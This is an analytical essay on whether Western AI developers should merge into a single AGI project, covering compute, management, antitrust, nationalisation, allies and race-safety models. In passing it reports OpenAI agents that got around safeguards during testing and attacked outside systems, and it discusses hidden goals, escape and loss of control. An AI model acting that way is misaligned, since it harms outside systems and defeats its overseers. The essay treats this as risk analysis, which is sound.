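Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss means better predictions. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Nearly all of the difference in scores came from later training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the scores aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic didn't test every model in the same way.

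A national project started in 2024 might have put most of its chips into a bigger GPT-4.5 and neglected the methods that produced o3. Several companies are less likely to all make the same mistake. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.5 and o3, so one organisation can pursue more than one idea if its managers allow it.

The part about compute supports pooling, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

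pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems as well as people. If research compute triples and nothing else changes, algorithms improve 3^0.45, or about 1.6, times as fast, so a sixfold algorithmic gain each year becomes about 19-fold. If hardware keeps growing at its normal rate, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast, and the merged project gains another four and a half months every year, rather than only once.

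That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out the extra researchers, who would make the merged project faster still, but it also assumes that good ideas don't get harder to find as the project uses them up and that companies learn nothing from each other. In reality, ideas spread through publications and staff who change jobs. METR's findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also make a merger look less urgent. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

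Chips and algorithms can also be hard to separate, because some algorithms only help much in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that tested the method only on the small run might give up on it. A project with more chips could run larger tests and would notice more such methods.

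### What would slow a merged project down?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that pooling compute would speed up American AI development. But they think a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas, and they don't know which effect would be larger.

One commenter thought the essay was still too optimistic, and that merging everyone into one project would be more likely to slow AI progress than to speed it up. The commenter argued that the speed of AI research depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run, so a badly run organisation could make less progress than a good one with a tenth of its budget. One of the authors tentatively agreed, but might have changed their mind if the merged project had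 far more compute than any company.

The commenter's best point was that when several companies compete, the West's position depends on the best of them, and nobody has to know in advance which one that will be. A single project has only one management, which is likely to be closer to average. Suppose three companies would progress at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the average pace. If the merged project is only average, it would lose two months a year compared with the best company, and the 4.4 months gained from pooling would be gone in a little over two years.

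Management does seem to vary this much. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a frontier model, and three of them had little to show for it. Meta had plenty of money but had suffered from internal dysfunction and repeated changes of leadership.

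Supporters of a merger could answer that Meta's chips would be more useful to a better developer. This is a good argument for moving the chips, but a government might not give them to the right people. Companies can also move them without government help, since OpenAI already buys huge amounts of computing power from other companies.

The merger itself would take time. Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024 by Berg and Ho's figures, need different software from Nvidia's. Engineers would have to rewrite code before models written for one type of chip could run efficiently on the other. The companies also use different research methods, and their leaders have been competing for years, so someone would have to decide whose plans to drop. Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety. Six weeks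 is about a third of the time that a merger of three equal companies would save, and combining them could easily take longer than that.

Some of the best researchers might leave. Many of them own shares in their companies and could afford to retire, and some wouldn't want to work for the military or live at a secure site. Vetting could exclude others, especially researchers born in China. These researchers could start new companies or move abroad unless the government stopped them. Losing a few could matter a lot if most of the important ideas come from a small number of people.

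Strict internal secrecy could also lead teams in a merged project to repeat each other's experiments, just as separate companies do. That would cancel out one of the main reasons for merging. Security officials usually want each person to know only what their job requires, which makes theft harder but also stops researchers from learning what another team has already tried.

A merged project might also give up its customers to concentrate on research, but this would help little. Only 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying users, so using those chips for research would bring a one-time gain of one or two months of progress. The project would lose its revenue, which taxpayers would have to replace. OpenAI's revenue alone was running at about $50 billion a year in late November. The developers would also learn less about how their models fail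 in real use.

These delays could quickly outweigh the benefit of pooling. The table shows how far ahead or behind the merged project would be, compared with where the leading company would have been without a merger, starting from a gain of 4.4 months.

| What happens after the merger | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 4.4 months ahead | 4.4 months ahead |
| Faster algorithmic progress, as in Greenblatt's model | 9 months ahead | 13.5 months ahead |
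| Three months of standstill, then normal pace | 1.4 months ahead | 1.4 months ahead |
| 20% slower throughout | 2 months ahead | 0.4 months behind |
| Three months of standstill, then 20% slower | 0.4 months behind | 2.8 months behind |

The losses in the table seem more likely than the large gain, at least if Congress or the president forced unwilling companies to merge. The benefit from compute is fairly predictable but only a few months, and one bad reorganisation could cancel it out. A voluntary merger led by the strongest developer might do much better. If AGI were only a year away, even a well-run merger would have little time to make up the months it lost.

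### Pooling without a merger

Companies could share some of these things and remain separate, but chips are harder to share. If three equal companies took turns using all their combined chips, each would have three times as many for a third of the time. A training run would finish sooner, but it couldn't use more operations in total. To train a larger model, the companies would have to train it together and share the result.

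Forethought suggests a version of this in which a central project does only pretraining and safety testing. The project would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as the best ones, and the companies would adapt and sell these models. They would still compete in the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress seems to have happened, judging by Kaplan's figures. But they would have to reveal their pretraining methods to one another, and they would all depend on the central project's choices.

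Forethought proposed a less drastic rule to prevent one developer from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell other developers any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew twentyfold a year, those models would be about nine months old. The rule would spread some of the benefits of research without ending competition, but it would also give Chinese spies more places to steal the models from.

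AI companies have already begun sharing safety research on a small scale. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures after OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's, and both want developers to use common measurements to decide when to slow down. OpenAI's founders also want shared standards, but they argue for keeping commercial competition, partly to keep power from becoming too concentrated (Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026)). Sharing safety methods could save work without revealing how to build a stronger model, although safety methods and methods for building stronger models sometimes overlap.

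Even limited cooperation carries legal risks. In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow improvements to their products, according to Infobae. Companies that pooled chips or research might face similar lawsuits unless Congress protected them.

Shared security is the most promising kind of partial pooling. Forethought points out that a single project would have fewer systems to protect, but would also give China a stronger reason to attack it, and perhaps to do so earlier. The government could instead provide strong security for several companies without merging them, or require them to pay for it themselves. This wouldn't stop distillation, which needs only a customer account, so the companies would also have to watch for suspicious customers and share what they found. If China gains about seven months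 by following American work, preventing even half of that gain would be worth almost as much as tripling the leading company's compute.

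## Does competition merge AI developers or keep them apart?

Competition will probably leave the United States with a few leading AI developers rather than one. High costs have already pushed at least one company, Elon Musk's xAI, towards renting its computers to stronger rivals. But the strongest developers earn enough to stay independent, and the US government has shown more interest in owning shares in them than in combining them.

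Some supporters of centralisation think it will happen anyway, so the West should set up a good project soon rather than end up with a bad one later. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought agree that the West should do this if centralisation were inevitable, but they don't think it is.

### Pressures towards a single developer

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the chips' price that the run used up. If the trend continued, a run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield points out that the computing cluster usually costs about ten times as much as the run, so even the richest companies would be "betting the company" on it. Anthropic has already signed agreements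 worth up to $807 billion for chips, computing power and data centres over the coming decade, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

A few companies also control most of the chips and the electricity to run them. Anthropic has promised Google about $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. All three resell Anthropic's Claude models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders. One of them could try to force Anthropic out of the market by refusing to renew a contract, though Anthropic would still have the others.

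A research lead could also become self-reinforcing once AI systems do most of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, a developer that automates its research a year late may never catch up.

Hadshar and Davidson take the danger of a runaway leader seriously. They believe a decisive strategic advantage could be made very unlikely by measures such as having outsiders oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, and requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. But only a government could impose these measures, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so the United States could still end up with a runaway leader.

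Officials might also decide that AGI is too important to national security to leave to private companies. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to become heavily involved, but they point out that it could use defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

### How many developers can the market pay for?

They answer the argument from cost by arguing that if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of developing it, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit.

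Suppose a frontier model costs 10 units to develop and the market yields 30 in revenue, split equally among developers. A single developer would make a profit of 20, and two would make 5 each. Three would break even, and four would lose 2.5 each.

Having one developer would reduce duplicated spending, since two developers spend 20 units in total on development and three spend 30. But a company decides whether to enter the market based on the 5 units it could earn, not the extra 10 the industry would spend. Hadshar and Davidson add that competition might produce enough new ideas to justify the duplication.

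The number of developers falls as costs rise, if revenue stays at 30 and they share it equally:

| Cost of developing a frontier model | Developers that can cover their costs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 35 | None |

If costs and revenue both rise tenfold, the market still supports three developers. Forecasts of enormous training costs therefore imply a monopoly only if revenue grows more slowly than costs.

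Equal shares are the weakest assumption. If the leader took 18 of the 30 units of revenue and two rivals took 6 each, only the leader would cover its cost of 10. Competition could also lower prices. If a second developer's arrival cut total revenue from 30 to 18, each would earn 9, which is less than its cost.

But a follower can often copy methods that the leader spent a lot to discover. If copying reduced its costs to 4 units, it could survive on less than a seventh of the market. Open-weight models help such followers, so they may increase the number of AI companies. However, they also give customers a cheap substitute for expensive frontier models, which reduces the revenue from those models and may make frontier work harder to fund.

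Anthropic's recent accounts are encouraging for competition. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Computing and infrastructure cost 55% of that revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. After all running costs, Anthropic lost $693 million over the half-year but made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion was more than the low end of what Belfield projected a single training run would cost in the mid-2030s.

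Anthropic's revenue from customers roughly covers its spending, but OpenAI may spend far more this year than it takes in, with investors funding much of its spending. If they stopped funding OpenAI before its revenue caught up, the number of independent developers could fall quickly.

### Rivals that share chips

xAI, Musk's AI company, has already partly dropped out of the race. SpaceX merged with it in early 2026, in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that xAI had built for its own models, according to The Standard's *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. Musk had written in February that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", but after meeting its staff he said he was impressed. He also said he was dissolving xAI as a standalone company and keeping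 its AI products inside SpaceX.

Both companies had business reasons to make the deal. Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was on course to grow 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Musk had spare chips and was about to take SpaceX public. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) compares the company to a property trust that earns its income from rent.

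This is a kind of concentration, because chips meant for one developer now serve two stronger ones. But it helped Anthropic stay independent and didn't require the companies to share research. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but can leave with three months' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

Large companies have also absorbed smaller ones without formally buying them. In 2025 Google reportedly agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hired its chief executive and several researchers. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* lists similar deals between Microsoft and Inflection AI, Amazon and Adept, and Meta and Scale AI. These deals concentrate talent in the largest companies, but none combined two of today's leading developers. Companies are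 also still entering the market. Amazon, for example, has released its own open-weight model, Ergo.

### Antitrust law, founders and investors

In the example above, two developers keep 10 units between them and a monopoly keeps 20. Their investors would gain from a merger because the merged company would pay for development only once. It could also raise its prices, since customers would have no other developer to choose. American antitrust law exists partly to prevent that, and section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition.

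Even limited cooperation between AI companies raises legal questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spent several weeks in late summer 2026 discussing safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver from antitrust law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one to work together on safety (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

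Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption, which reportedly became part of the annual defence bill. It would let companies share information about AI escaping control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. AI companies also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed this request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

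An administration that objects to a joint slowdown would probably also object to a private merger of the leading companies. It could still support a government project, and Congress could exempt that project from antitrust law. Antitrust law is therefore a much stronger obstacle to a merger the companies choose than to one the government wants.

Personal rivalries also make mergers harder. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and its seven co-founders plan to keep control after it sells shares to the public. A majority of them will direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on important company matters, so investors would have trouble forcing a merger on them. Musk's deal with Anthropic shows that enough money can soften such rivalries, although he gave up only computers and kept control of his company.

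### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Anthropic had insisted on limits to how the government used Claude, because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This let officials bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defense work.

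Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. In August, a federal court in California struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking out. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The ruling doesn't prevent other parts of the federal government from using Claude.

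Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, since it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

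The Pentagon's ban on one of the country's best AI developers suggests that the government isn't trying to unite them. The Pentagon could remove Claude partly because it could buy other companies' models, which gives it a reason to want several suppliers. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its own restrictions into a model. If officials want a model that no private company can restrict, they may decide to build one themselves or take control of a company that can. The dispute therefore makes a voluntary project less likely and a compulsory one perhaps slightly more likely.

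### Nationalisation and part-ownership

During the dispute, in March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism. Alex Karp, who heads the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would invite nationalisation if they took people's jobs and refused to help the military. Neither remark is strong evidence that nationalisation is coming. Altman was describing what might be best, and he kept raising private money for OpenAI.

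Public ownership became a more serious proposal in June. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies and put them in a sovereign wealth fund, which would give the public a share of the profits and a say in how the technology develops. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with Altman and others at AI companies about voluntarily giving the government shares. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that a partnership with the public would be "a beautiful thing".

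OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund to which it would donate shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that by early July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give up a 5% stake. Anthropic stayed out of these plans. Amodei has instead proposed taxing AI companies to pay for a universal basic income, according to Chivers' *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026).

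A 5% stake would leave the companies competing much as they do now. The government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on its board. It has stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump has considered adding Nvidia. A government with shares in several developers could favour them over others but would have little power to make them share their research.

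Sanders's plan could go much further toward merging developers, because he also wants board seats. A government that owned half of every leading developer could tell them to pool their chips, even if it had acquired the stakes only to spread the profits. It would also have less to gain from competition between companies it partly owned.

Cost makes a complete takeover unlikely. Anthropic was reportedly valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in the autumn, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost $2.9 trillion to $3.4 trillion, or at least 11 years of an Apollo-sized budget, not counting new chips. Seizing them without full payment would bring lawsuits and strong political opposition, as Belfield notes. Ackerman (2026) still argues for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, on the grounds that the country can't leave such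 a dangerous technology with a handful of very rich owners.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, says nationalisation has already begun, because he counts subsidies, export controls and public purchases as early forms of it. This reasonably describes the state's growing role in AI, but none of those measures has to reduce the number of developers. Washington was alarmed about AI several times in 2026 and responded with voluntary agreements, previews of new models and talk of buying shares. It would probably move to a single project only after a much worse shock, or if one company pulled far ahead.

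### Would America's allies join or build their own?

An American project might not include the rest of the West. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all have companies that the chip industry depends on, including ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips. Belfield therefore proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He compared it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and their level of access depended on their contribution. He admitted the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

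The partnership would start with a pilot, in which governments would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would pay for larger clusters. Later they could give the partnership priority for the best chips and bring the remaining private and national projects into it, so a successful partnership would eventually become a centralised project.

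Belfield ranked this allied project against private companies and a purely national project. In his judgement, it comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a harmful race and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. Feasibility may matter most, since the United States would have to share benefits it might prefer to keep. He expects Washington to make the final decisions, with allies able to object or withdraw.

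If the United States excluded its allies from an American project, they could withhold their resources or use them for a joint project of their own. The Netherlands and East Asian countries could provide the chips, Britain and Canada the researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia the electricity. Belfield thinks this would at least slow the American project compared with China's, which gives Washington a reason to include its allies. He doubts they would do it, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American protection against China.

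Allies would also need far more money. Belfield cites a proposal for the European Union to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, or €14 billion to €20 billion a year. Anthropic alone was spending about $18 billion a year on computing in the first half of 2026. Withholding chips would be a stronger threat than building a rival project, but it would work slowly, because American data centres would keep the chips they had already bought. If AGI were only a year away, an embargo might come too late to have much effect.

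Allies would have more influence before a joint project started than afterward. Once an ally had helped fund a cluster on American soil, guarded by American security agencies, it might have to leave most of its contribution behind if it withdrew.

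## Does having fewer competitors make a race safer?

Having fewer competitors would probably make the race safer if nothing else changed, because a developer with fewer rivals risks less by spending time on safety. But merging the leading Western developers would also turn a contest between companies into one between countries, and losing might then matter much more to each side. A merger would help most if it gave the West a clear lead and the government was willing to give up some of that lead to make AI safer.

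### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model that later research on AI races often builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

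A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capabilities, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking the win from a rival gains it se. Its expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the cost:

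se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. The number of teams and their enmity appear in it only multiplied together, so doubling either does the same harm.

### When teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. The race is safest in the case above, where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

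If that lead is Δ, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ to overtake the leader, and that level would also be its chance of a safe success. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to it. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that much safety without tempting the runner-up to overtake. When the top two teams are almost level, Δ is tiny and the leader takes hardly any precautions.

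This result assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) finds that when small advantages matter less, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, because some learn that they are far apart and compete less. AI companies publish many test scores, so they already know roughly who is ahead. Whether this makes them more careful probably depends on how close the scores are.

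### Merging four Western developers

Suppose there are four Western developers and one Chinese one, with μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.4. If nobody knows any team's capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the four Western teams merge and enmity stays the same, the formula gives 1.25, which is above the maximum of 1, so both remaining teams choose complete safety. But if the race becomes a contest between nations and e rises to 1, safety is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5, the same as before the merger.

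The paper's other formulas give the chance of disaster when teams have more information:

| What each team knows | Five teams, e = 0.4 | Two teams, e = 0.4 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 68% | 52% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 60% | 35% | 67% |

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they show how much a merger's benefit depends on enmity. In the no-information case, going from five teams to two helps only if enmity rises less than 2.5-fold. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the merger does harm once enmity passes about 0.84.

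There are good reasons to expect enmity to rise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that countries in a geopolitical contest care more about being ahead of their opponent than about safety, because defeat seems immediate and misaligned AI seems distant. Average enmity could also rise without anyone becoming more hostile. Suppose each Western developer has an enmity of 0.2 towards each of its three Western rivals and 1 towards the Chinese one. Its average is (3 × 0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.4. If the four Western developers merge, their only rival is the Chinese developer, so the average rises to 1.

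The merger looks slightly better, though, if the Chinese developer also has an enmity of 1 towards all four Western teams, because it then cuts more corners from the start. Solving the model with these numbers gives a 59% chance of disaster before the merger and 50% after it.

### What the model leaves out

The teams in this model choose their safety level once, agree about the danger, and face no government regulation. Regulation could matter more than the number of companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models American companies that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers while AI takes over AI research.

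| Gan's illustrative scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 81% |
| Three companies under a common limit on research | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 47% |

A racing company slows down too little because it counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and because any delay lowers its chance of leading the market. A common limit delays every company equally, so none loses its place. If only one of three companies slows to that limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%.

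The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common limit still reduces the risk to about 4%. But the model has no Chinese competitor, and its ideal limit would extend the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. The United States could hardly do that with China about six months behind. The 12-month limit is more realistic, and it reduces risk slightly more than removing one of the three companies does. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

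*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes a stronger economic case for consolidation. It assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and finds that splitting it among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. Companies may even keep racing when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. Consolidation improves the outcome in some of the paper's cases.

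A publicly funded project that puts safety first could make a race safer by encouraging private companies to be more careful, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Such a project could exist alongside the companies, so this finding doesn't necessarily favour merging them. It also assumes that the project is cautious, and one set up to beat China might not be.

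Companies can also react to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, once the danger is high enough, each prefer to stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop before the technology passes a certain point. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or strongly suspects that the other never will, they may race until disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms pause while their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but race once it is far beyond.

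American companies can watch each other fairly easily, since they share customers, investors and outside evaluators, and staff move between them. Merging them would leave China as the only rival, and it is the hardest to observe. But only two parties would then have to agree, which could make a deal simpler if they found a way to check that both were keeping it.

Developers disagree about how dangerous AI is. When several of them compete, the least cautious one can pressure the rest to match its speed. A single project would replace their different judgements with one, which would help only if the people in charge were more cautious than that developer.

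### More projects, more chances of failure

Any developer that builds AGI might build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals the developer didn't intend. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, having fewer developers would be safer. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With two developers, it is 19%.

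By the same calculation, the four Western developers have a 34% chance of failure between them. A merged project would therefore reduce the risk as long as its own chance of failure stayed below 34%. It could be managed quite badly and still meet that threshold, which makes this one of the better arguments for a merger.

But the risks aren't independent, because Western developers train their models in similar ways and a flaw in the common method could affect all of them. In the extreme case, where either all the Western projects fail or none do, merging them would not reduce the risk. A merged project might also train several powerful systems, each of which could fail. With more computing power, these systems might be more capable and so more dangerous.

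Fewer projects also mean fewer defenders. If one developer's system got out of control, other companies could use their own models to find and contain it. After a merger, the best AI outside the combined project might be much weaker than the escaped system. Extra projects are therefore most dangerous if attack is much easier than defence, because a single failure could do enormous harm before anyone stopped it.

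### Rivals that check one another

Competition can also make companies more careful. Forethought calls this a race to the top, in which developers examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and build safer products because customers want them. A single project would have less reason to do any of this. Its staff might be the only people who knew enough to find a serious fault, and they would have to report it to their employer.

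When Anthropic recently promised outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, OpenAI said it would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, after some of its AI agents got around safeguards during testing and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies already have strong reasons to make AI safe, and points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same.

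Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is another example. Citing the model's ability to hack, the company waited nine weeks before releasing a similar model to everyone. Competition didn't force Anthropic to sell its best model immediately, but its own staff could use the model throughout. The restriction reduced the danger from criminals and spies, but there is no sign that it slowed development of more powerful AI.

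All these cases involved harm that customers, reporters or prosecutors could trace to a company. A model that secretly pursues its own goals inside a laboratory is much harder to detect, and a safer rival may not win customers by avoiding the problem. Races to the top probably work best for preventing hacking, privacy breaches and visible misbehaviour, and worst for preventing the loss of control of a system more capable than its makers.

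Governments could strengthen the useful kind of competition without merging companies. They could require outside testing, publish the results and protect employees who report problems. Forethought thinks regulating the bad effects of racing between Western companies is fairly feasible. If so, the alternative to a merger is several regulated companies, which would be safer than the unregulated race in the models.

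### Would a project spend its lead on safety?

A larger lead over China could give the West more time for safety work, even if it had to speed up first to gain that lead. Forethought thinks the best time to slow down is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research is especially valuable and AI first threatens human survival.

The formula s = Δ/e from Armstrong and colleagues shows why this is a serious argument for merging. Suppose complete precautions would take a developer 12 months. An American company that is one month ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.4, would choose a safety level of (1/12)/0.4, or about 0.2. If all the American developers merged, their nearest rival would be Chinese and about six months behind. The merged project could choose a safety level of 0.5 even with an enmity of 1. If pooling three equal companies added the 4.4 months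 estimated earlier to its lead, the project could choose almost 0.9.

The one-month gap and the 12-month delay are guesses, but the effect doesn't depend much on them. American companies are close together, so each can justify rushing by pointing at the others. A merger would remove that excuse and leave China, which is further behind, as the remaining rival. In this version of the model, a merger makes the race safer even though enmity rises. The merger would help less if China sped up in response or stole more of the merged project's work.

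A lead over China matters only if the project slows down in time. In Gan's scenario, companies racing at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering work to AI that beats top human experts in every scientific field. The second half of that progress happens in the last three months and accounts for three-quarters of the danger. The project's leaders would have to slow down just when the system was improving fastest and victory looked closest.

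Pausing would be especially difficult for a project that politicians had created to beat China. They would have asked voters for enormous sums by warning that China might win, so a pause would look like giving China a chance to catch up. Nobody would know the exact size of the lead. An official who expected a six-month lead but feared it was only two months would hesitate to use three months on safety. Forethought expects that a pause might therefore be politically harder for a central project than for a private company, even if the project had a larger lead than the company would have had.

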